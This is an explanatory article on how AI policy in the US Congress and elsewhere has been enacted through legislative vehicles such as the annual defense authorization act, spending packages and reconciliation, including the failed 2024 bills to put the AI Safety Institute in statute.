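# How Legislative Bundling and the Choice of Bill Have Shaped AI Policy

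## What a legislative vehicle is, and why the choice matters

A legislative vehicle is the bill that carries a provision through a legislature, whether or not the bill is about the provision's subject. Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are sometimes put in a standalone bill, which covers only that subject, but often they are part of a larger bill. The US Congress has made most of its AI law in the yearly defense act, and the Canadian government put its proposed AI act inside a privacy bill. The European Union changed its AI Act through an omnibus, which in EU usage is one proposal that amends several existing laws. Elsewhere, an omnibus bill is any bill that makes or amends law on many subjects.

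The choice of vehicle largely determines who writes a rule's final text, how long other legislators have to read it, whether they can vote on it separately, and in some cases when it expires. It is harder to say whether the choice also determines if the rule passes, because politicians consider a rule's chances when they choose its vehicle.

### Five routes to the statute book

In the United States, a member of the House or Senate introduces a standalone bill, which then goes to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee can call witnesses and rewrite the text in an open session, but its chair decides whether to do either, and most bills get neither. On the House floor, the majority party's leaders set the length of debate and choose which amendments members may offer. Uncontroversial bills go through a faster procedure that allows forty minutes of debate and no amendments but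 requires a two-thirds vote. In the Senate, members can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so a united minority of 41 can stop most bills. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override the veto.

Few laws now follow this whole path. Gluck, O'Connell and Po (2015), in *Unorthodox Lawmaking, Unorthodox Rulemaking*, reported that in the first year of the 2011–12 Congress, fewer than 10 percent of enacted laws had gone through committee, the floor and a formal conference between the House and Senate. More than 40 percent had skipped committee in both chambers.

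The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy each year, is a must-pass bill, meaning that legislators feel bound to enact it by a certain date. The two Armed Services Committees write it, and members offer hundreds of amendments, many unrelated to defense. In several recent years the Senate never passed its own version, and the senior members of the two committees settled the final text in private. Each chamber then votes once on the whole bill, with no practical chance to amend it, and the Senate needs 60 votes to reach that final vote. Formal conferences were a limited safeguard against provisions that neither chamber had passed. Grossman (2006), in *Tricameral Legislating*, found that conference committees were increasingly adding such provisions and that Congress almost always enacted the result.

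The NDAA is an authorization, a law that creates or continues programs, sets their rules and permits Congress to fund them. Despite its size, it provides no money. The money comes from appropriations acts, and the Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out anything without one. An NDAA can therefore require a department to open an AI testing office that has no budget.

Congress is supposed to pass twelve regular appropriations bills for each fiscal year, which begins on October 1. Most of this money is available for that year only. After September 30 an agency can still use it to pay for commitments it has already made, but not to make new ones. Policy conditions tend to lapse too. A rider is a provision attached to a bill on another subject, and the typical spending rider forbids an agency to use the money in that act for some purpose. The ban therefore expires with the money unless its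 wording clearly covers future years.

The appropriations committees draft these bills, and the rules of both chambers discourage including policy in them, though the House often waives its rule. When the bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually extends the previous year's funding and conditions to a set date. Party leaders and senior appropriators then often combine the unfinished bills into an omnibus, which gets one vote in each chamber and needs the support of 60 senators to reach a final vote in the Senate. Of 345 appropriations bills enacted for fiscal years 1986 to 2014, 154 became law inside an omnibus, according to a count that Gluck and colleagues cite. The Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* compares these packages to the last train out of the station, and they attract other measures because they may be the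 last chance to pass them.

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, avoiding the 60-vote hurdle. The two chambers first agree on a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The committees write their parts, and the budget committees bundle them into one bill. Senate debate is capped at twenty hours, after which senators may still force votes on one amendment after another with almost no discussion. The Byrd rule, named for Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, bars provisions without a real budgetary effect. Any senator can object to such a provision, the presiding officer rules with the parliamentarian's advice, and keeping it in the bill takes 60 votes. Because of this rule, senators recast the 2025 moratorium, a time-limited ban on state AI laws, as a condition on federal funds.

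In a parliamentary system, ministers mostly decide what goes into a bill, civil servants draft it, and a party majority normally passes it. In Britain and Canada, the lower house first votes on the bill's general principle, a committee then goes through it clause by clause, and the house votes on the finished text. Members can propose amendments throughout, but few succeed against the government's wishes, and the majority can limit the time for debate. The final vote covers the whole bill, although since 2017 the Speaker of Canada's House of Commons has been able to split the vote on a bill whose parts are unrelated. If parliament dissolves before a bill is finished, the whole bill dies. In the EU, only the European Commission proposes the text. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on amendments, usually in closed negotiations, before each votes on the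 result.

### What political scientists have measured

Omnibus bills have no official definition, and legislators use the word in titles as they please. In *Hitching a Ride*, Krutz (2001) therefore counted a major bill as omnibus if it spanned at least three broad policy areas, or ten narrower ones, and was more than one standard deviation longer than the average major bill. Of 1,180 major bills that Congress considered between 1949 and 1994, 242 (about a fifth) met this definition, and more than 98 percent of those became law. Gluck and colleagues, drawing on a source with a different definition, put the omnibus share of major legislation in more recent Congresses lower, at about 12 percent.

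Krutz then looked for smaller bills inside the large ones. He used the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress, to identify 3,190 bills that had received serious consideration between 1979 and 1994. Leaders had attached 511 of them, or 16 percent, to an omnibus bill. Of those, 98 percent became law, compared with 28 percent of the bills that went on alone. Health had the most attached bills, with 66, followed by defense with 54.

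More recent work does the matching by computer. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call a bill that becomes law as a provision of another bill a "hitchhiker". When hitchhikers are counted as successes for their sponsors, Congress looks more productive than the usual tallies suggest, and also less partisan and less dominated by senior members. More Senate bills became law as hitchhikers on House laws than on their own. The method probably misses some cases. *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, an earlier report of the team's preliminary findings, did not yet count bills that were enacted through a later Congress's laws or only in part. Much AI text has become law in one of these ways.

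The main work on how long provisions last once enacted is legal scholarship. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, treats a sunset clause as a change in the default. A permanent law stays in force until someone assembles the votes to repeal it, while a law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless someone assembles the votes to renew it. Because passing anything is so difficult, the side that only has to wait has a large advantage. Elbridge Gerry recognized this in the First Congress, where he argued that without an expiry date a president or a single chamber could block the repeal of a tax law.

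Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially suited to newly recognized risks, because legislators act before they know much and the expiry date forces them to reconsider. He traces this reasoning to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that Congress would have to debate the army again, in public, at each renewal. Gersen's test case was terrorism after September 2001, but the reasoning fits AI at least as well.

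In practice, legislators may not look again. Kysar (2011) argued that sunset clauses tend not to give them better information or more flexibility, and even Gersen concedes that a renewal may get less attention than the original law did. Using evidence from US states, Jones and Quandt found in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Otherwise, the dates become symbolic.

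An appropriations rider can last much longer than its formal one-year term. Congress has carried a restriction on embryo research in a yearly spending bill since 1996. Gluck and colleagues describe how the rule's opponents could not get it out of the larger deal, and how two presidents resorted to directives to fund stem-cell research in spite of it.

### The dispute over bundling

Defenders of large bills argue that they build coalitions, because legislators will accept an item they would otherwise vote against in order to pass another. Presidents make the same trade. In 1985–86 Ronald Reagan wanted to abolish the Small Business Administration and had promised to veto its renewal, but he signed an omnibus bill containing it because he favored other parts. Opponents object that members lose a separate vote on each item. Members cannot reject one item without rejecting the whole bill, and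 voters cannot tell from the roll call where their representative stood on it. Many US state constitutions address this with a single-subject rule, which limits each bill to one subject. Congress has no equivalent, and since the Supreme Court struck down the line-item veto in 1998, presidents cannot veto single items either.

Krutz argues that leaders avoid overloading the vehicle because they risk a revolt or a veto. His data fit this argument. The more space the *Almanac* gave a bill, the less likely leaders were to include it in a package, and this was the largest effect he found. He admits that the test is indirect. Even if leaders do hold back, their restraint keeps prominent measures out of packages and would not stop an obscure provision with large effects.

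Time also affects the choice of vehicle, because Congress has few hours on the floor and many committees with overlapping claims. In 1982 a lapsed airport program needed the agreement of nine committees, and its backers attached it to a tax bill instead. Norman Mineta, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, was glad of the result, because on its own the bill would have drawn contentious amendments. Critics of bundling object to much the same thing, since some of the time saved would have gone to debate.

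In the worst cases, members have almost no time to read a bill. Senator John McCain said that members could see the 1998 omnibus only on the day before the vote, in pieces scattered around a cloakroom. When a reporter asked Senator Byrd whether he knew what was in it, he replied that only God did. Roll Call's *When Congress Acts in the Dark of Night, Everyone Loses* (2004) argued that such haste leads to mistakes, after faulty language on access to tax returns got into a rushed bill. But a rushed package may include provisions that were developed earlier. The 2008 bank bailout passed under extreme pressure, yet its section on insurance cover for mental illness came from a bill that the Senate had passed the year before. The haste of a vehicle is therefore weak evidence about how carefully Congress considered any one provision, and one has to look up whether that provision had its own hearings.

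Bundling also helps pass minor bills that nobody opposes but that Congress has no time to consider separately. J. D. Hayworth, a congressman from Arizona, used an omnibus bill to transfer a parcel of national forest to the small community of Alpine for a school. But more significant measures can pass the same way. A December 2014 spending bill undid a contested part of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms without hearings.

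Critics add that party leaders do the drafting, at the expense of the committees that know the subject. The best evidence against this criticism is Casas and colleagues' finding of a less hierarchical Congress. But a hitchhiker is by definition something a member had already introduced as a bill, so their count excludes clauses that leaders or lobbyists write during the last week of negotiations.

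### Four questions for any provision

These disputes are hard to settle in general. For a particular provision one can get further by asking four narrower questions.

- **Scrutiny.** Did a committee that knows the subject examine the provision, and did it hear from outsiders? How long was the final text public before the vote? Could members amend the provision or vote on it alone?
- **Durability.** When does the provision expire on paper, and how long has it lasted in fact? The embryo-research rider is the warning against confusing the two. A provision can also fade without expiring, if Congress never funds it.
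- **Preemption.** In the United States this means the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can override state law outright, or attach conditions to federal money and leave states to decide whether they want it. The wider question, which applies in other countries as well, is whether the measure moved power between central and local lawmakers.
- **Ease of amendment.** If AI systems change, who can change the rule, and how fast? A regulator might manage it in months, and a bill that returns every year offers a regular opening. A permanent statute may need the whole procedure over again.

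The second and fourth questions are in tension because a rule that is easy to update is usually also easy to remove, and a firm that must plan around it may prefer a worse but more stable rule.

### Why comparing vehicles can mislead

Leaders did not choose bills for omnibus packages at random, so the gap between Krutz's figures, 98 percent and 28 percent, cannot be read as the effect of getting into an omnibus bill. Krutz estimated how much different factors raised the probability that a bill would be attached, and reported each effect at its largest, for a bill that otherwise had an even chance. Opposition in Congress raised the probability by up to 30 percentage points, and opposition from the president by up to 39. Being on the majority party's agenda raised it by up to 27 points, and coming from a policy area divided among many committees by up to 41.

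These influences distort the comparison in opposite directions, so the two percentages alone don't show the vehicle's net effect. Bills with opponents would have done badly alone, so the raw gap may understate how much the vehicle helped them. Bills that the majority's leaders cared about might have passed anyway, which inflates the gap.

Political conditions also affect which vehicles are available. *Too Weak to Govern*, a study of Senate appropriations over nearly four decades, shows that majorities turn to omnibus spending bills when they are small, divided and ideologically far from the minority. In those years, a contested standalone bill would struggle whatever its merits. The choice of vehicle can also change a provision's content. Drafters who need to satisfy the Byrd rule write a different provision than they would for a standalone bill, so a comparison of the two vehicles is partly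 a comparison of different provisions.

Cases are more informative when one factor stays the same. If nearly the same text fails in one bill and passes in another a few months later, its content can hardly explain the difference, although the politics may have shifted in between. Provisions that negotiators dropped from a package are also informative because a list of enacted riders leaves them out.

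## The annual defense bill as the main source of federal AI law

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) 65 years running, and since 2018 it has put most of its AI law there. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had happened inside the NDAA. The AI sections passed before ChatGPT still matter because later laws refer to them.

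### From two sections to about twenty

President Trump signed the defense act for fiscal year 2019 in August 2018. It had two sections on AI, according to CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), a think-tank commentary. Section 238 required the Secretary of Defense to write a strategic plan for AI and, within a year, to name one senior official to coordinate the work. Inside Global Tech (2018), a legal blog, summarized the purpose as developing AI and moving it into operational use.

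The other section set up the independent National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress asked it to review the whole field and report back within six months, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018). The commission delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

The FY2021 act went much further by including a complete statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which had begun as a separate House bill in March 2020. The statute is largely civilian and is now a chapter of the U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. It created a White House office for AI and a committee of agencies to coordinate research, and it required a strategic plan that officials must revise at least every three years. It also required the National Institute of Standards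 and Technology to write what became the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023.

Trump vetoed that defense bill in December 2020. He objected that it did not repeal Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, and that it would rename army bases honoring Confederate officers. Neither objection concerned AI. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 and the Senate, on January 1, 2021, by 81 to 13, which made the AI initiative law along with the rest of the bill. A standalone version would probably not have drawn a veto, since Trump had himself called for a national AI strategy in 2019, but it might have died for lack of floor time.

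Five days before the override, Trump had signed the AI in Government Act as part of the year-end spending package. The House had passed it as a standalone bill in September. It created an AI center at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, and gave the White House budget office 270 days to tell agencies how to use and acquire AI. Unlike the usual spending rider, it did not expire with that year's funding.

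The budget office issued government-wide guidance on acquiring and using AI in March 2024, about two and a half years after the deadline. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that the guidance still did not exist. By then, 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI in total.

The Advancing American AI Act, which became law as part of the FY2023 defense act, built partly on earlier laws. It required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. It also directed the budget office to consider the National Security Commission's recommendations when writing its overdue guidance. An earlier defense act had created the commission, and a spending package had ordered the guidance.

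The FY2025 act gave a statutory basis to the AI Security Center, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had set up on its own authority in 2023. Before the act, a new director could have closed the center without asking Congress.

The FY2026 act became law on December 18, 2025. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Several concern AI that the Pentagon buys and uses (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

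Section 1512 requires a department-wide AI security policy that addresses data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. Section 1513 requires security standards for contractors that develop or host AI for the department. Section 1532 bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and High Flyer, the fund linked to it, but allows case-by-case waivers for research and some national security work. Section 1533 requires a common method for assessing AI models.

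Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to plan for AI systems that do not exist yet, up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI). An earlier version of the bill defined AGI as systems that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Kraus points out that the final act uses the term without defining it.

Sections 6601 to 6604 apply to the intelligence agencies:

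- Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.
- Section 6602 has the agencies identify AI systems that others could reuse, and track how well their systems work.
- Section 6603 requires testing standards for publicly available models that agencies run in classified settings.
- Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

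Counts of AI provisions vary by source. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), a list for government contractors, has 20 entries and describes the total as nearly triple the previous year's, which would put FY2025 at about seven. Kraus discusses further sections on topics such as supply chains. The criteria differ too much for reliable year-to-year comparisons, but the number has clearly risen from two sections in FY2019.

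### Two definitions of AI

Section 238 contained the first definition of AI in federal law. The definition has five overlapping tests, and a system qualifies if, for example, it learns from data or solves tasks that need human-like perception or planning. Dalton argues in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* that this breadth suited the Defense Department, which wanted to coordinate and fund many programs under one heading. The drawback is that the definition may cover ordinary automation, which tempts offices to relabel old software as AI. Dalton also credits section 238 with creating the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but the department set up the center in June 2018, two months before the act became law.

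The 2021 initiative act defined AI differently, as any machine-based system that works toward objectives set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. Congress took most of this wording from a 2019 recommendation of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

According to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), Presidents Biden and Trump used the 2021 definition of AI in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. Biden's main AI order reproduced it in full. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and three days later signed one that adopted the same definition by reference. By November 2025, several states had also passed AI laws with similar definitions.

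The extent of the defense bill's influence on the state laws is uncertain, because a legislature that uses this wording may have taken it directly from the OECD. Colorado's AI act follows a later OECD revision that Congress has never adopted. The executive orders are better evidence of that influence because they cite the statute itself.

Congress has been less consistent than the two presidents. The Advancing American AI Act uses the 2019 definition, and so does the budget office's 2025 memo to agencies. Nathan Walker, in his chapter on the 2021 text in Cavello and colleagues' handbook, treats this as a mistake. It looks more like a habit, because sections 1533 and 1535 of the FY2026 act also define AI by reference to section 238. Both definitions are in force, so agencies have to check which one applies to each duty.

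Both definitions also predate ChatGPT. The 2021 text does not mention generating content, and its reference to human-defined objectives fits poorly with AI agents that set their own intermediate goals. Walker thinks it can still be read to cover generative AI, since prediction underlies generation, but wants Congress to replace it. It is not obvious what the replacement should be. Margaret Mitchell argues in the same handbook that the OECD's revised definition is less clear than the original. Congress has passed five defense acts since the 2021 definition became law without changing either definition.

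### The assessment framework and the Pentagon's strategy

Section 1533 ran into more difficulty after enactment. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads a team that must write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The deadline for forming the team was June 1, 2026. The framework is due a year later, and the department must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 1, 2028.

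A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems will have few users and so fall outside the required assessments.

Three weeks after the act became law, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration now also calls the Defense Department. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under the strategy, vendors must be able to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, which is a primary criterion for buying. Contracts must permit any lawful use. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly to waive requirements that cause delays.

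The board may waive only non-statutory requirements, so it can't waive section 1533, which is an advantage of putting the framework in a statute. But the section sets no minimum scores or grounds for rejecting a model, so the department decides how strict the framework will be. The memo tells the officer who leads the team to act as a "Wartime CDAO" and to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Kraus thinks the result may be less focused on safety than the statute suggests.

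The timetable adds to that concern, because under the 30-day rule the department could replace a vendor's model several times before the first assessments are due. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 also gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its procurement so that it could bring in new models quickly. That deadline fell about eight months before the one for the section 1533 framework.

Congress asked for caution, but like the Pentagon it also asked for speed. Under the statute, the framework's purpose includes the "rapid development or procurement" of AI models. Section 1513 also requires the department to weigh the benefits of security rules against how much they would slow AI down. Kraus sees the two branches as broadly in agreement on cybersecurity.

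Staffing may limit the framework more than either document does. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence*, the review underlying that article, GAO recommended in October that the department address these staffing needs and define who is responsible for what. GAO also noted that the Chief Digital and AI Officer used to report directly to the deputy secretary but has reported to the under secretary for research since August 2025. GAO did the review because the Senate committee's report on the FY2025 defense bill asked for it.

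The steering committee in section 1535 is harder to track. The department had to set it up by April 1, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it had done so, though the act does not require an announcement. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. It must meet quarterly and send Congress one report, and the department must publish the unclassified part. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the department's plans. Basumallik and colleagues think sustained interest from even one or two members of Congress could decide whether the committee does serious work.

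### Committee jurisdiction

Nearly all of these provisions regulate the government because of how Congress divides its work. The Armed Services committees face little outside resistance when they write rules on what the military uses, buys and must report. Rules for private companies usually belong to the commerce committees. If negotiators put such a rule in the defense bill, the chair of the committee that claims jurisdiction can object, and the negotiators have a strong reason to give way because they need the whole bill to pass.

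An early version of the FY2026 defense bill included a housing measure that the Senate Banking Committee had approved unanimously. French Hill, chair of the House Financial Services Committee, opposed including it, citing too little support among House Republicans, and negotiators removed it, according to Wilson (2025) in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

The same rule lets other committees add provisions when they agree. The intelligence committees attach their own yearly authorization bill to the NDAA, which is how sections 6601 to 6604 got there. The AI initiative of 2021 mostly concerned civilian science agencies, and its annual report goes to more than a dozen committees, which suggests how many had an interest in it. Yet even these added laws deal with agencies and research programs rather than companies that develop AI. The FY2026 act limits American investment in Chinese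 technology, but negotiators dropped a proposal to preempt state AI laws, which would have mattered far more to developers. The enacted AI provisions therefore leave state regulation of private AI almost untouched.

The Pentagon can still influence private developers as a customer. The FY2019 act kept the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of government networks in this way, and section 1513 will do something similar with security standards. A Senate bill of October 2026, sponsored by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would take the method much further (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who has access to their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), report a theft of the weights within 72 hours, and report worrying behavior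 by a model within seven days of finding it material.

These duties resemble those one would expect in a general law on frontier developers, but they would apply only to the Pentagon's suppliers. In May 2026 the department signed agreements with eight technology companies and left out Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute over limits on military use. A frontier developer without a large enough Pentagon contract would have no duties under such a law, however capable its models were.

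### Revision and expiry

The yearly bill gives Congress a regular chance to correct its own AI provisions. For example, section 1531 of the FY2026 act amended section 1532 of the FY2025 act, which dealt with a roadmap for the Pentagon's high-performance computing. The Secretary of Defense must now make sure that plans for data centers on military bases account for the centers' energy and usage requirements. Congress could do this with a short section in a bill that was going to pass anyway, whereas a standalone amendment would have needed its own floor time. Section 811 of the FY2026 act amended or repealed 86 provisions of earlier defense acts to simplify procurement.

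More often, Congress adds to an earlier provision. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department can change or waive by itself. The FY2024 act required the department to brief Congress within 30 days of any change. The FY2025 act added annual reports on the weapons the department approves and deploys under the directive. Section 1061 of the FY2026 act required written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration.

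Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to get another notice when a waiver runs longer than expected. Notice at each step keeps Congress informed, but it does not fix the policy itself. In June 2026 the president ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

Several AI provisions have end dates:

| Provision | Defense act | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | FY2019 | Closed October 2021 |
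| Section 238 definition of AI | FY2019 | No end date |
| National AI Initiative | FY2021 | January 1, 2031 |
| 2021 definition of AI | FY2021 | No end date |
| Annual reports on autonomous weapons | FY2025 | December 31, 2029 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee (section 1535) | FY2026 | December 31, 2027 |
| Task force on isolated test environments for AI (section 1534) | FY2026 | January 1, 2030 |
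| Model assessment team (section 1533) | FY2026 | December 31, 2030 |

The expiration dates have different effects. When the model assessment team ends, another part of the department must take over its duties, and the Secretary must report on that successor for three years. The steering committee has no successor, although its strategy may well concern systems that arrive after the committee ends. The AI initiative expires in 2031, but the definition that came with it has no end date and will probably outlast it.

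### Do these provisions pass unnoticed?

Kraus writes that AI provisions are "buried" in a 1,259-page law, where they may get less news coverage. Basumallik and colleagues say the NDAA has "quietly" become one of the main ways Congress shapes AI policy. The final passage of the FY2026 bill supports these complaints about low visibility. MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee released the compromise text, more than 3,000 pages in that format, on a Sunday night. The House passed it that Wednesday and the Senate a week later, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Members did not vote separately on the AI sections in that final text.

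The reply is that the main examination happens earlier, in committee. The House committee publishes drafts and amends them in open session. The Senate committee does most of this work in private, and the final negotiations are also private, but members and staff who know the subject review the text at both stages.

The history of section 238 supports this. In April 2018, the House committee published a draft that would have created an AI oversight council, with its own definition of AI, as C4ISRNET reported in *A new council could advance artificial intelligence for the military*. The committee's May text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5515* (2018), kept the council, but the final act relied on a single senior official instead. After enactment, the committee returned to section 238 at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the Pentagon's AI work.

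GovWin IQ compared the final FY2026 act with the earlier House and Senate versions. Nearly all the AI provisions in the drafts survived. Six of the 20 items on its list had been in neither draft, and the complaint that provisions escape committee review is strongest for these. But four of the six, including sections 6601 and 6603, are in the part of the act that covers the intelligence agencies. The intelligence committees write their own bill, so they may have examined these provisions even though the defense drafts did not include them. The other two concern biological data for AI and AI in cybersecurity training.

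Interested outsiders also followed the bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says it lobbied directly for one of the security provisions. Harper (2025) described the steering committee's duties for the trade site DefenseScoop the day after the text came out, and Tech Policy Press published a critical survey of the AI sections before final passage. These observers were mostly specialists, and by then the text was nearly settled. A representative who thought the 500-user threshold in section 1533 was too high could object in the final vote only by opposing the entire $900.6 billion defense authorization. The House passed the act 312 to 112, and the roll call does not show what members thought of its AI sections.

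## Two AI measures dropped from year-end packages in December 2024

In the last weeks of 2024, members of Congress tried and failed to attach two AI measures to must-pass bills. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, a basis in statute. The other was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images, including AI-made ones, posted without the consent of the person shown. The act became law as a standalone bill five months later, but the institute still has no statute of its own.

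### Two bills for the AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. A later president could therefore close it, and the July 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, as MeriTalk noted at the time.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act. The committee's amended text would have given NIST 90 days to establish the institute, which would have helped companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI systems. The institute would have tested systems using public information or information that companies volunteered, and it would have had no enforcement power. The bill also included prize competitions, a NIST foundation that could accept private donations,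 and a testing program run jointly with the Department of Energy. The testing program would have covered threats such as offensive hacking and biological weapons, and it would have ended after seven years, while the institute had no end date.

The House counterpart, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), would have created only a testing center and a supporting consortium of outside groups. It would have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025 and ended the arrangement after six years. It also would have barred government bodies from using information that a company shared with the center to regulate that company.

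Committees in both chambers approved the bills by voice vote. Opposition in the Senate Commerce Committee on July 31, 2024, came from Ted Cruz, its senior Republican. One of his amendments would have replaced the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order and anything similar, but no other senator supported it, according to Axios (2024). The committee accepted another Cruz amendment, which would have directed the White House science office to warn agencies against AI guidance that treats one race or sex as superior or calls the country fundamentally racist.

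The House Science Committee approved its bill in September, two days after the sponsors introduced it. FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills* reports that Democrats on the committee supported the bill but disliked two parts of it. Zoe Lofgren thought the new name would confuse people at home and abroad. Haley Stevens offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove the $10 million figure so that Congress could provide more. The Republican chair, Frank Lucas, replied that NIST had spent only $5 million on all its AI work that year. Staff expected to settle the differences between the two chambers' bills in conference.

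Industry also supported the idea. In an October letter, the technology trade group ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) asked Congress to write the institute into law before the end of the year. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signatories. Representative Jay Obernolte, the House sponsor, told NOTUS for *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* that he was "highly confident" at least part of the bill would move, either in the defense bill, on its own or in another bill.

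### Why the deal failed

Negotiators published the fiscal year 2025 defense bill on December 7. It contained few AI provisions. Axios reported that it left out the AI package that House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had been negotiating to put in a must-pass bill. Three days later, Schumer said on the Senate floor that he and Johnson had agreed to get AI legislation done by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" from the talks after the November elections (Congressional Record (2024)).

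Schumer's speech suggests a smaller group, since he thanked two Republican senators for their help and blamed a handful of others. Axios likewise attributed the failure to a few Republican hold-outs, including Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee. Cruz saw the bills as extending Biden's approach to regulation and had called the proposed body a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and big technology companies. Young said nobody had ever offered a substantive objection and that he would happily rename the bill.

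Cruz had far more power in talks over a package than in committee, where he could argue but would be outvoted. His power in those talks was much like that of the committee chairs who can get items dropped from the defense bill. He also lost nothing by waiting, since Republicans would control both chambers and the presidency in January.

The failure in December doesn't show that the sponsors chose the wrong vehicle. A standalone bill would have needed either several days of Senate floor time, which was scarce in December, or unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Cruz could have blocked that too. The sponsors probably had a better opportunity in the autumn, before the election changed the incentives. The committee did not formally report the Senate bill until December 18, almost five months after approving it (FastDemocracy's *Future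 of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*). That delay suggests the sponsors and leaders were counting on a package.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute did not need the bill to exist, because NIST already had statutory authority to work on AI standards and testing, some of it from the defense act for fiscal year 2021. But the institute lacked money. Congress gave it $10 million in March 2024, in the same round of spending decisions that cut NIST's total budget by nearly 12 percent. In July it received another $10 million, a one-time payment from a federal fund for modernizing agencies' technology.

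Neither bill would have solved this problem, because an authorization only permits spending. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, told NOTUS that without more money the legislation was "just noise". After the December deal collapsed, Congress funded the rest of fiscal year 2025 with stopgap bills that mostly kept spending at the previous year's levels, so the institute had little prospect of a larger budget with or without a statute.

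Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but the institute continued to operate. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and criticized the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI became the main government contact for AI companies that want their systems tested. It was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities. Lutnick also told it to oppose foreign rules he considered burdensome to American companies. In September, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found behind American models in performance and security.

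A statute would have prevented some of this. The Senate bill would have set the institute's name in law and required it to work on detecting AI-generated content, consult its consortium at least four times a year and report to Congress annually. But the House bill had already removed "safety" from the name, and both bills kept company participation voluntary and let the administration decide which risks to work on first. The main benefit would have been protection against closure, but the institute was not closed in 2025.

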